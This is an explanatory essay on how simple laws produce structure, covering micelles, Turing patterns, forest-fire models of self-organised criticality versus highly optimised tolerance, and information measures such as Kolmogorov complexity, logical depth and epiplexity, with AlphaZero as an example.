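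### Why soap molecules form clusters

Sodium dodecyl sulfate, a detergent found in many shampoos, has a tail of twelve carbon atoms that does not mix with water and a charged head that does. In water at 25°C, its molecules mostly stay separate at low concentrations. Above about 8 millimoles per litre, they gather into micelles, roughly spherical clusters of about 60 molecules with their tails inside and their heads facing the water.

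The tails gather mainly because of the water. Water molecules next to a tail have fewer ways to bond with one another, and they regain some of this freedom when the tails cluster together. McKenzie calls the resulting attraction an effective interaction, meaning that it summarises the behaviour of many water molecules as if it were a force between the tails.

A simple equilibrium model explains why there is a threshold. If n molecules must come together to form a micelle and c is the concentration of single molecules, the concentration of micelles is proportional to cⁿ. With n = 60, increasing c by 10% multiplies the number of micelles by 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. The concentration of single molecules cannot rise far above the threshold because almost all the detergent added beyond it goes into micelles. The model ignores the sodium ions that bind to the heads. Because n is finite, the change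 happens over a narrow range of concentrations and is not perfectly sharp like the transition in an infinite Ising grid.

Geometry gives the approximate size of a micelle. The oily core can't have a radius much greater than the length of a stretched tail, about 1.67 nanometres, or there would be a hole in the middle. Each tail takes up about 0.35 cubic nanometres, so a sphere of that radius has room for about 56 tails.

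No molecule contains a plan of the micelle, and nobody places the molecules one by one. People made soap for thousands of years before chemists proposed in the early twentieth century that micelles exist. Soap makers wanted clean cloth, and the micelles that help remove grease formed without anyone intending them. Modern manufacturers can choose a detergent for the concentration at which it starts to form micelles, but they have no more control over individual molecules than earlier soap makers had.

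### How diffusion can create a pattern

Diffusion normally evens out concentrations, as when a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. In 1952 Alan Turing showed that it can instead make them uneven when two substances react. Suppose one substance, the activator, promotes the production of both itself and a second substance, the inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. If the inhibitor diffuses much faster, a small excess of activator can keep growing in place while the inhibitor spreads outward and suppresses the activator nearby.

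Let u and v be the small departures of activator and inhibitor from a uniform balance. Near that balance,

rate of change of u = au + bv + D_u × (curvature of u),

rate of change of v = cu + dv + D_v × (curvature of v).

The curvature terms describe diffusion, and D_u and D_v set how fast each substance spreads. The worked example uses a = 1, b = −2, c = 2 and d = −2. Without diffusion, disturbances die out if a + d is negative and ad − bc is positive. Here they are −1 and 2, so a well-stirred mixture stays uniform.

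Now disturb the mixture with a ripple shaped like cos kx, where a larger k means a shorter wavelength. Diffusion wears down the two parts of the ripple at the rates D_u k² and D_v k², so a becomes a − D_u k² and d becomes d − D_v k². Their sum is even more negative than before. The ripple can therefore grow only if the other stability condition fails, meaning that

(a − D_u k²)(d − D_v k²) − bc < 0.

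Multiplying this out gives

D_u D_v k⁴ − (aD_v + dD_u)k² + (ad − bc) < 0.

The left-hand side is a U-shaped curve when plotted against k². It dips below zero for some wavelength exactly when

aD_v + dD_u > 2√(D_u D_v (ad − bc)).

If both substances diffuse equally fast, this can't happen, because the left-hand side is then the shared diffusion rate times a + d, which is negative. In the example, with r = D_v/D_u, the condition becomes r − 2 > 2√(2r). This holds when √r is greater than 2 + √2, so the inhibitor has to diffuse more than about 11.7 times as fast as the activator.

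At r = 10 every ripple fades, but at r = 20, with D_u = 1, ripples with wavelengths between about 7.2 and 17.4 units grow and all others fade. The reactions and the diffusion rates set the approximate spacing of the pattern, whatever the size of the container. The calculation covers only the beginning of the process, because as the ripples grow, other effects limit their height and determine whether the pattern becomes spots or stripes.

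### Turing patterns without an organism

Finding a real example took nearly four decades, partly because small molecules in water tend to diffuse at similar speeds. In 1990 Castets and three colleagues in Bordeaux reported a standing pattern in a reaction between chlorite, iodide and malonic acid. The reaction took place in a gel, which prevented currents from stirring the chemicals, while fresh chemicals diffused in from opposite sides. Rows of spots appeared about a fifth of a millimetre apart and lasted as long as the supply continued. *Diffusive Instabilities and Chemical Reactions* (Borckmans, Dewel and colleagues, 2002), a review that three of the experimenters helped to write, dates the discovery to 1989 and links it to the development of such open reactors.

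Luck also played a part. The team had added starch to the gel to make the iodine compounds visible. Chemists later found that the starch binds these compounds and slows the spread of the activator, helping to produce the necessary difference in diffusion.

The gel contained no organism, only simple molecules in vast numbers, so by any ordinary reading of the definition it is a knowledge-out system. Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless classify Turing patterns as knowledge-in, because they take the evolution of the parts into account.

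Both classifications can be correct if the labels apply to particular systems rather than to kinds of pattern. The gel is then knowledge-out, and an animal whose stripes form in this way is knowledge-in, although the same inequality holds for both. In the animal, evolution may have adjusted the reactions and the diffusion rates until r passed the threshold. It did not have to specify where each stripe goes, because the instability produces the arrangement. According to *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch’s ideas*, the biologist Pere Alberch similarly held that genes give cells properties such as stickiness and the ability to migrate, and that organs then form through physical and chemical self-organisation.

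Even so, evolved parts are not enough to make a system knowledge-in. Many plants produce malonic acid, an ingredient of the gel. If a chemist extracted it from a vegetable instead of buying a synthetic version, the molecules and the spots would be the same. The parts' history matters only if evolution shaped a property the pattern depends on.

*Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution* (Newman, 2019) offers a possible middle category. Newman calls tissues "biogeneric" when evolved cells give them properties that follow the same physical laws as non-living materials. For example, embryonic cells can sort themselves like oil and water. Chemical patterning fits the category less well, because Newman considers the signaling between cells more complex than anything in the non-living counterparts.

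For an animal's stripes, "biogeneric" is more informative than either original label, but using it assumes that biologists know the mechanism. McKenzie notes that many developmental biologists still doubt that Turing's model applies to real animals. Later work showed that any network with short-range positive feedback and long-range negative feedback can make similar patterns, including one in which cells signal to each other without two diffusing chemicals.

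### How much the experimenter puts in

One objection is that knowledge-out systems look simple only because somebody has simplified them. The Bordeaux team chose the chemicals, their concentrations and the gel, and had to keep supplying the reaction with fresh reactants. *Des structures de Turing à la chimiomécanique* (Boissonade, Dulos and De Kepper, 2009) likewise describes such patterns as forming in systems kept out of equilibrium by a permanent supply of reactants. The Bordeaux team was also looking for Turing patterns, so the spots were a target property.

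Even so, the gel is not a knowledge-in system. The experimenters wanted a pattern, but they chose only a few settings, such as temperatures and concentrations, and none of these specified where a spot should go. To paint the spots, they would have had to supply each position. The chemicals entered evenly across each face, so the supply varied from one side of the gel to the other but not along the rows in which the spots formed. The spacing came from the reactions and diffusion and did not match any dimension of the reactor.

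Physicists also simplify when they give every pair of neighbours in an Ising model the same coupling. But the simplicity of the large-scale behaviour can't come entirely from the choice of model, because the model's critical exponents agree with measurements on fluids that nobody built to resemble it. This agreement is an example of universality. The argument is strongest near a critical point. Far from one, the magnetisation at a given temperature depends on the particular material.

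### Does molecular structure follow from quantum mechanics?

A more fundamental objection is that the explanations of quartz and micelles began with atoms already joined in definite shapes. According to McKenzie, the philosopher Robin Hendry regards molecular structure as evidence of strong emergence, which would mean that no one could deduce it from quantum theory alone. If so, chemists have been adding the shapes to the theory themselves, and the simple laws produce less than they seem to.

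Isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, are the main evidence for this view. Three carbon atoms and four hydrogen atoms can form propadiene, propyne or cyclopropene, which have different properties. The basic quantum equation includes only the particles and the forces between them, so it is the same for all three. To derive a molecule's shape from it, chemists normally use the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which first solves for the electrons with the nuclei in fixed positions. Critics object that this assumes the structure it is supposed to explain. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright adds that it contradicts quantum mechanics, which does not allow a nucleus to have both an exact position and an exact momentum at once.

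McKenzie rejects both arguments. The calculation fixes the positions of the nuclei only in its first stage. In the second stage, the nuclei have their own quantum wavefunction, which spreads them over a range of positions. The approximation works because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and researchers can calculate the corrections, which are usually small. As for isomers, one equation can have several solutions, and the different shapes appear as separate peaks in the probability of finding the nuclei in particular arrangements.

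Direct calculations now support this reply. McKenzie cites recent work by Lang and colleagues, who treated electrons and nuclei alike in a molecule of three deuterium nuclei and two electrons, without the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. They obtained the triangular structure seen in experiments. This is strong evidence against the claim that structure can never be derived from the full theory, although the molecule is much simpler than detergent or quartz.

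Ammonia and mirror-image molecules are harder to explain, because an isolated one can be in the kind of quantum mixture that Anderson described. McKenzie argues that the surroundings disturb most such molecules enough to destroy the mixture, but he accepts that physicists still dispute how this leads to one definite outcome. Some philosophers think the whole problem of molecular structure is just the measurement problem of quantum mechanics. McKenzie thinks this problem doesn't arise for most molecules, because their nuclei have a single most probable arrangement.

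Even if Hendry were right, quartz would still be a knowledge-out system, because the extra law or principle of chemistry required would be the same for every silicon atom and would not be acquired from the crystal's surroundings. A bottle of propyne does depend on its past in one respect, since the chemist's procedure determined which of the three isomers it contains. But the procedure selected from a few structures that the laws already allow, much as a cooling magnet ends up magnetized either up or down.

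## Engineered systems that look self-organised

A magnet shows critical behaviour only if something holds it close to the right temperature. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that many systems reach a critical state on their own, and other researchers soon applied the idea to earthquakes, forests and living things. In the late 1990s the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle replied that organisms and machines owe their complexity mainly to design by engineers or natural selection. Their dispute predates the terms "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" but concerns much the same distinction.

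Both sides wanted to explain power laws. The sizes of events follow a power law if the share of events of size s or larger is proportional to s^(−α), where α is a fixed exponent. With α = 1, events of size 10s or larger are a tenth as common as events of size s or larger, whatever the value of s. Human height doesn't follow a power law, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality* (2013) lists earthquakes, solar flares, wildfires, city populations and computer files as cases where researchers have found "heavy tails", meaning that huge events are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

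### Self-organised criticality

Critical states are usually unstable, so they should be rare in nature. According to the Runestone Academy textbook chapter *Critical Systems*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld set out to solve this puzzle. Their answer, self-organised criticality, is that some systems move towards a critical state from any starting point and stay there without outside control.

The standard example is an idealised sandpile. Grains fall one at a time on random cells of a grid. A cell that reaches four grains topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear. While the pile is nearly empty, most grains stay where they land and the pile grows. Once many cells are nearly full, a single grain can start an avalanche that carries sand over the edge. Growth and loss balance at an average of about 2.1 grains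 per cell, without anyone setting that average. Avalanches then range in size from a single toppling to most of the pile.

A model forest can behave similarly. Each cell of a grid is either empty or holds a tree. Trees sprout in empty cells with a small fixed probability, and lightning very occasionally strikes a random cell. If it hits a tree, fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through cells that share a side. Growth joins small clusters of trees into large ones, and fires mostly remove the large ones, so the density of trees becomes roughly steady and fires of widely different sizes keep occurring.

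### Sparks and yield

Carlson and Doyle used a simpler version of the forest, in which a single spark falls after all the trees are in place. Suppose first that each cell holds a tree with the same probability, independently of the others. At low densities the trees form small separate clusters. At a density of about 0.593, the percolation threshold, a giant cluster appears that spans the grid.

The yield is the average fraction of cells that still hold a tree after the spark. On a very large grid below the threshold, a fire destroys a negligible share of the forest, so the yield equals the density. Above it, let P be the fraction of all cells that belong to the giant cluster. The spark hits that cluster with probability P and then burns a fraction P of the grid, so the average loss is P². If ρ is the density, the yield is

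Y = ρ − P².

At a density of 0.8 nearly every tree belongs to the giant cluster, and the yield is only about 0.16. A fully planted forest burns down completely. Random planting reaches its highest yield, about 0.59, at the threshold.

### Highly optimised tolerance

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, asked what happens if someone who knows where sparks are likely to fall arranges the trees to maximise the yield. They used a 32-by-32 grid with most of the sparks near one corner. In one version, a program covered the grid with trees except for straight firebreaks, and searched for the best number and positions of firebreaks. In the other, which they compared to natural selection, a program started with bare ground and repeatedly added a tree wherever it would raise the expected yield most.

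The second program never looked ahead and examined only a tiny fraction of the possible forests, yet it reached yields above 0.9. Nothing special happened when the forest's density passed 0.593. The resulting forest consisted of compact patches separated by lines of empty cells. The patches were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare. Carlson and Doyle call this kind of state highly optimised tolerance.

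Two firebreaks are enough to raise the yield well above that of the best random forest. If they divide a large, fully planted grid into quarters, a spark burns only one quarter and the yield is about 0.75. A later letter by the same pair, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), reports that even small amounts of design move the percolation model into the new regime.

The designed forests also have power-law fire sizes, although the sparks themselves do not follow a power law. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived this result with a calculation that is especially short for a single row of trees. (This Newman is a physicist, not the biologist who wrote about embryos.) Take the length of the row as 1. Let p be the density of sparks at some place, s the length of the patch there, and a the yield lost to each firebreak. Per unit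 of length, fires cost ps on average and firebreaks cost a/s. The total is smallest when

s = √(a/p).

So where sparks are a hundred times rarer, patches should be ten times as long. Now suppose that sparks become exponentially rarer along the row, with p = e^(−x/L)/L at distance x from one end and L much shorter than the row. The chance of a spark falling beyond x is e^(−x/L), which equals Lp. Fires of size s or larger start only where p is at most a/s², so

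probability of a fire of size s or larger = La/s².

This is a power law with α = 2. The same method gives α = 1 + 1/d, apart from small corrections, for a forest in d dimensions and a broad range of spark distributions.

### One firebreak in a row of 100 sites

A smaller example makes the cost of such a design clear. A row has 100 sites, with a firebreak at one of them and trees at the other 99. The forester expects one spark, somewhere in the first ten sites. With the break at site 11, the fire burns ten trees and 89 survive. If the forester picks the site for the break at random, about 45 survive on average. (Site 10 would be slightly better than site 11, saving about 91 on average, because a spark might land on the break itself and burn nothing.)

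If the spark instead falls beyond the break at site 11, it burns 89 trees and ten survive. The table compares the average number of surviving trees when the forester is right about the spark with the average when the spark is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 sites.

| Position of the firebreak | Spark in the first ten sites | Spark equally likely anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Site 11 | 89 | 19 |
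| Site 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chosen at random | 45 | 33 |

The break at site 11 is the best of the three for the sparks the forester expected and the worst for sparks in general. It also fails if even one seedling takes root there, because the whole row is then connected and any spark burns all 100 trees.

Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as "robust, yet fragile". Their examples include computer networks, which cope well with the loss of a router but can fail because of a software bug, and organisms, which survive many kinds of stress but may suffer badly from a change to a single gene. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue more generally that complexity in highly evolved systems arises mainly to provide robustness, and that it can then create new fragility. The row of trees is a small example of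 this, since the firebreak that protects the forest is also where one seedling does the most harm.

### The two mechanisms compared

Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, claim that the two theories predict "exactly opposite features". Their comparison covers the following points.

| Feature | Self-organised criticality | Highly optimised tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal arrangement | Generic, uniform, similar at every scale | Structured, varied, different at different scales |
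| Robustness | Generic | Robust, yet fragile |
| Density and yield | Low | High |
| Size of the largest events | Infinitesimal | Large |
| Shape of large events | Fractal | Compact |
| Cause of the power law | Internal fluctuations at a critical point | Robust performance |
| Exponent α | Small | Large |
| α in d dimensions | About (d − 1)/10 | About 1/d |
| Number of things a designer can adjust | One | Unlimited |
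| Effect of modelling in finer detail | None | New structures and new sensitivities |
| Response to outside forcing | Uniform | Variable |

The entry for the largest events reflects the shape of the burned areas. A fractal cluster has holes at every scale, so on a very large grid even the biggest one covers a negligible share of the cells, while a compact patch between firebreaks can cover a substantial share. This can look odd at first because self-organised criticality is famous for its catastrophes.

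Finer detail makes no difference to the self-organised forest for the same reason it makes little difference to a magnet near its critical point. In a designed forest, a more detailed map might show a gap in a firebreak, which would change the forecast completely.

The exponents are the easiest entries to check against data. In two dimensions, if the minimum fire size is raised tenfold, fires above it should be about 79% as common under self-organised criticality and about 32% as common under highly optimised tolerance. Newman, Girvan and Farmer put the measured exponent for real forest fires at about ½, which corresponds to the 32% figure. However, their calculation for the designed forest gives 1½ in two dimensions, and Carlson and Doyle's early simulations gave about 1.

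Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, later explained part of the disagreement. The value 1/d comes from a model with a limited supply of barriers, and 1 + 1/d from one with so many barriers that patch size varies smoothly from place to place. A third model, a row of trees with sharp cuts, gives an exponent of 2 for its smallest fires and 1 for its largest. They found that 1/d agrees well with data on wildfires, web file sizes and power cuts. This is respectable support, but a theory that allows both ½ and 1½ for the same forest is hard to refute by measuring the exponent without first establishing how plentiful the firebreaks are.

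### What event sizes reveal

Fire sizes can follow a power law both in an unplanned forest and in one with carefully placed firebreaks, so the sizes alone do not show which kind of forest produced them. Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of a designed system. The sizes may not even be enough to establish a power law. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality* explains that several heavy-tailed distributions look much alike over a limited range of sizes, especially in small samples. Other outward measurements, such as language models' test-score curves, raise a similar difficulty.

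*New Trends in Astrophysical Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) reports that the numbers of solar flares fall with increasing length, volume and thermal energy along power laws with slopes of about 3.3, 1.7 and 1.8, all consistent with a model of self-organised criticality. This is weaker evidence than three independent matches would be, because if a flare's volume grows roughly as the cube of its length, a slope of 3.3 for length already implies about 1.8 for volume. The best reason to rule out design here is that nobody built the Sun and no process selected it for good performance, which astronomers knew before they counted flares.

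We have no such background knowledge to settle the question for living things. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a review, states that many biological systems, from gene regulation to activity in the brain's cortex, operate near a critical point, and cites bursts of nerve-cell activity whose sizes follow power laws. It adds that this state makes an organism more sensitive to stimuli and better at processing information. If so, natural selection could have favoured criticality, which would then be a target property, and a brain near a critical point would still be a knowledge-in system.

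Carlson and Doyle propose making small rearrangements to a system, or replacing its special parts with more random ones, to test whether it was designed. If either changes the system's behaviour radically, it was probably designed. For example, moving a few trees in a large random forest does not change the distribution of fire sizes, but moving the same number into the firebreaks of a designed forest joins patches together and lets fires spread much further.

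Changing where sparks fall also distinguishes the two forests. In the random forest, the distribution of fire sizes does not depend on where sparks fall. In a forest designed for sparks concentrated in one area, spreading them evenly makes large fires more common than small ones, because evenly spread sparks hit large patches most often. The firebreaks contain information about the old pattern of sparks, and that information becomes misleading when the pattern changes. In the terms of Krakauer and colleagues, the designed forest is a knowledge-in system and the random one is knowledge-out.

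Engineered parts are easy to overlook while they work, because much of their complexity exists to make the whole system behave simply. Water in an ordinary rough, winding pipe becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number (a measure of how strongly the flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity) below 1,000. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to about 100,000, though slight roughness in the wall or a little vibration can disrupt it. A person who saw only the calm water might attribute the calm to the water rather than the pipe.

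### A more cautious designer

A designed system need not produce power laws at all. Newman, Girvan and Farmer point out that a forester who maximises the average yield treats the loss of 90% of the forest as only 1.8 times as bad as the loss of half. Most people would consider it far worse. They therefore gave the forester a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, the utility is

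u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α.

Here α measures the forester's attitude to risk and is not a power-law exponent. At α = 1, the forester cares only about average yield. At α = −3, losing 90% of the yield is about 143 times as bad for the forester as losing half, with both losses measured against the case with no fire.

The cautious forester divides up the largest patches, even in places where sparks are rare. Small fires still follow the old power law, but large ones become much less common, and for negative α the chance of losing the whole forest drops to zero. In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, caution lowers the average yield only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Newman, Girvan and Farmer call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. They also expect gaps in firebreaks and unexpected sparks to do less damage to such forests, but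 they argue for this without simulating it.

Whether a designed system shows power laws therefore depends on what its designer wants. Using power laws to identify optimised systems would miss the forests of cautious designers. Newman, Girvan and Farmer leave open whether natural selection simply maximises average performance, as the incautious forester does, or over long periods also favours designs that survive rare disasters.

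### A forest with many owners

Few large systems have a single designer. Many companies and users with different interests built the internet, and power grids developed in much the same way. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a simulated forest of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots and gave each plot to an owner who cared only about the trees on it. The number of owners ranged from one, as in Carlson and Doyle's model, to 16,384, one per cell. Lightning was most common near one corner. A program repeatedly let owners improve their plots in response to everyone else's until it approximately reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no owner can gain by changing only their own plot.

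The problem with having many owners is clearest in a single row of sites where lightning is equally likely to strike anywhere and planting is free. One owner of 10,000 sites does best by leaving a gap after about every 99 trees. If each site has a different owner, an empty site earns its owner nothing, while a tree usually has some chance of surviving. So all the owners plant, or all but one, and if the row is full, a single strike burns every tree.

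On the square grid, however, forests with fewer than 256 owners usually performed nearly as well as those with one. Neighbours came to share firebreaks that ran across several plots, although nobody had told them to cooperate. But owners also built firebreaks far from the dangerous corner to protect themselves from neighbours' fires. This lowered the total density of trees, and with as few as 16 owners the firebreaks were spread almost evenly over the grid.

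That even spread made the forest less fragile. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to a random place, performance fell much less in forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners than in the forest with a single owner. Large fires became steadily more common with more owners, as in a self-organised forest, but with many owners the fire sizes no longer followed a power law.

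An owner shapes each plot in these forests in response to the risk of fire, so the structure still comes from outside. But with 16 owners, someone who saw only a map of the firebreaks would learn very little about where lightning strikes, and could easily mistake the forest for a self-organised one.

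## How much information a system takes in

The firebreaks in Carlson and Doyle's designed forest contain information about where sparks fall, and the random forest contains none. Counting such information would provide a way to measure the difference between knowledge-in and knowledge-out systems. Several methods of counting it exist, but they give very different answers for some trained networks.

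### The shortest program

Anything a computer can store is a string of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of the program p. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can begin with a translator. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very short program. A string recording a million coin flips almost certainly has no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than possible strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

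Now let a deterministic process f turn x into f(x). One way to print f(x) is to print x and then run f on it, so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a small constant for joining the two programs. A deterministic process can therefore add almost nothing beyond its own description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this result as a puzzle, because machines seem to learn a great deal from such processes.

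An elementary cellular automaton is a good example of the limit. It is a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule takes eight bits to write down, and there are 256 rules. If rule 30 starts from a single black cell and runs for a million steps, it fills a triangle of about a trillion cells, much of which looks random. Describing the whole triangle takes only eight bits for the rule, about 20 for the number of steps, and a short program to apply them.

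Description length seems well suited to distinguishing knowledge-out from knowledge-in systems. A closed system that starts out simple and follows simple deterministic laws can't end up with a long description, so any system that has one must have got the extra bits from its surroundings or from chance. Organisms and trained networks appear to have long descriptions. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits. A network with 175 billion 16-bit weights takes up 2.8 trillion bits.

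A network's weights may appear to have no short description, but someone might always find a shorter program that produces them. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that within any formal system, nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Finzi and colleagues say that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So even if every attempt to compress a network's weights fails, nobody can prove that its shortest description is long.

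A bigger problem is that this measure also counts random detail as information. *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (Zurek, 1989) applied it to physics, using the length of the smallest program that reproduces a physical state at a chosen resolution. At the finest resolution quantum mechanics allows, the air in a four-litre box takes about 34 bits per molecule, or more than 10²⁴ bits in all. By this count, the gas contains hundreds of trillions of times as much information as a human genome, even though a gas is one of the clearest examples of a knowledge-out system.

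The description of the gas becomes simple again only if one ignores the individual molecules, and the same is true of a snowflake. An atom-by-atom description of a snowflake would be enormous, but at the resolution of a photograph, the laws of freezing and the temperature and humidity along its path determine much of its shape. Those conditions came from outside, so even a snowflake takes in a little structure from its surroundings. Kolmogorov complexity can measure how much a system has taken in only after someone has chosen a coarse-graining that removes the noise.

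### A chess program that taught itself

AlphaZero is a harder case because it took in almost nothing from outside, and the difficulty is not noise. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the AI company DeepMind built it. Given a chess position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for each move and estimates the result as a number v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own.

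The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The sum runs over the possible moves, with p for the network's probability of a move and π for the probability from the search. The network thus learns to predict results and to reach at once the conclusions that the search reached slowly. The next search starts from a better network, so it finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

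AlphaZero started with random weights and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the finished version won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against it. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules, a network whose layout matched the board, a cap on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, which set how much the program experimented. They gave it no human games and no advice about openings or the value of pieces, but it still discovered the twelve most popular human openings.

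AlphaZero's weights are the result of running a training program on the rules of chess and a stream of random numbers. Computers usually generate such numbers from a short seed, so the megabytes of weights have a description hardly longer than the training program. By Kolmogorov's measure, AlphaZero therefore gained almost no information from its 44 million games, although in practice small differences in timing among thousands of chips add some randomness.

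Perfect play has an even shorter description: search every sequence of moves to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. A programmer could write this in a few dozen lines of code, but nobody could run it to completion. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and at Stockfish's speed of 70 million positions a second, visiting each one once would take more than 10²⁹ years. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second and still beat Stockfish, because its network directed the search to the moves that mattered. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this reduction in search, because it measures a program's length, not its running time.

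It is also unclear whether AlphaZero is a knowledge-in system, because such systems take in structure from complex surroundings, and "complex" can mean different things. The rules of chess fit on a page, but their consequences are very hard to work out, and AlphaZero's network had to learn about those consequences. The network's structure clearly depends on the game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, although the same method trained a strong network for each game. If surroundings count as complex when their consequences are hard to work out, AlphaZero is a knowledge-in system that takes in structure from a simple set of rules.

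### Counting time as well as length

In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth. Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's online course site, defines it as the time it takes to reproduce an object from its shortest description. Bennett's definition also allows programs slightly longer than the shortest one. Otherwise, an object would count as deep even if a program one bit longer could produce it a million times faster.

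Deep strings have short programs that take a long time to run. Repetitive strings are shallow because their short programs finish quickly. Strings of coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program is essentially a copy of the string with an instruction to print it. AlphaZero's weights appear to be deep, because the only known way to get them from a short program is to play millions of games.

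Logical depth also helps describe knowledge-out systems. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) proposes that the answer is logical depth. When a system organises itself under simple laws, its Kolmogorov complexity barely increases, but its later states can take much more work to compute than its starting state.

Logical depth is limited because it measures the computation needed to produce an object but not whether the result contains anything people can use. The last thousand digits of a year-long calculation can be very deep even if a reader finds no pattern in them and learns nothing from them that applies elsewhere.

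### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues tried to measure this usable part, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They consider an observer who has a fixed amount of computing time, T, and wants the shortest possible description of some data X. The description has two parts, a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data given those probabilities. The best program is the one that minimises

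|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E means the average over the possible data. Only programs that finish within time T are allowed. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the average number of extra bits is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

Suppose, for example, that the data are a million bits long and the observer has three programs that are fast enough.

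| Program | Length in bits | Extra bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the main regularities | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
| Uses rare regularities as well | 300,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 |

The program that uses the main regularities has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could reproduce the data exactly but would take a century to run. Both values would stay the same for an observer with only a day to run programs, but for an observer with a century, the 1,000-bit program would be the best one and the epiplexity would fall to 1,000 bits.

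This accounts for AlphaZero, because a player with realistic computing limits can't search every line, so the best available program has to contain a good deal of knowledge about positions. Encrypted messages, by contrast, have almost no epiplexity. A short program can produce them, but they look random to anyone without the key, so their time-bounded entropy is nearly as high as possible.

### Learning from simple rules

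Finzi and colleagues tested their measure, epiplexity, on three cellular automata. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. To estimate epiplexity, they had each network generate data for training a second one, and added up the gaps between the two networks' predictions during training. The total is roughly the number of bits needed to reconstruct the second network.

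- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. After 48 steps the row has simply moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produced output that the networks could not predict at all. The time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was close to zero.
- Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The networks' predictions kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

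All three rules take eight bits to write down, so their Kolmogorov complexity could hardly explain the difference. A method two to ten times faster uses only how far the prediction error falls during training and how long that takes. It is less rigorous and typically gives values several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

In another experiment with rule 54, more computing power first increased the epiplexity and then abruptly reduced it. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter description, and they extracted more structure as the power increased. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with a much shorter program. Finzi and colleagues think that the direct networks had learned how the travelling patterns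 behave and the step-by-step networks had learned the rule itself. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the description lengths and did not look for the patterns inside the networks.

If this view is right, an effective theory of the patterns is useful enough to justify its length only for an observer who lacks the computing power to run the rule. The patterns exist for every observer, just as a gas has a pressure even when someone tracks every molecule.

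*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the output of a deterministic simulator, but the epiplexity of that output can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code. Whether it collapses depends on how much computation the code takes to run. AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start but still had plenty to learn, because nobody can play out every possible game.

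Epiplexity is of limited interest unless the structure it measures is useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of human chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. Both formats contain the same information in Kolmogorov's sense, up to a small constant. It is easy to work out the final position from the moves but hard to predict the moves from the final position, and the format with the final position first gave the higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from this format were better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Structure can transfer to a new task, but Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee this.

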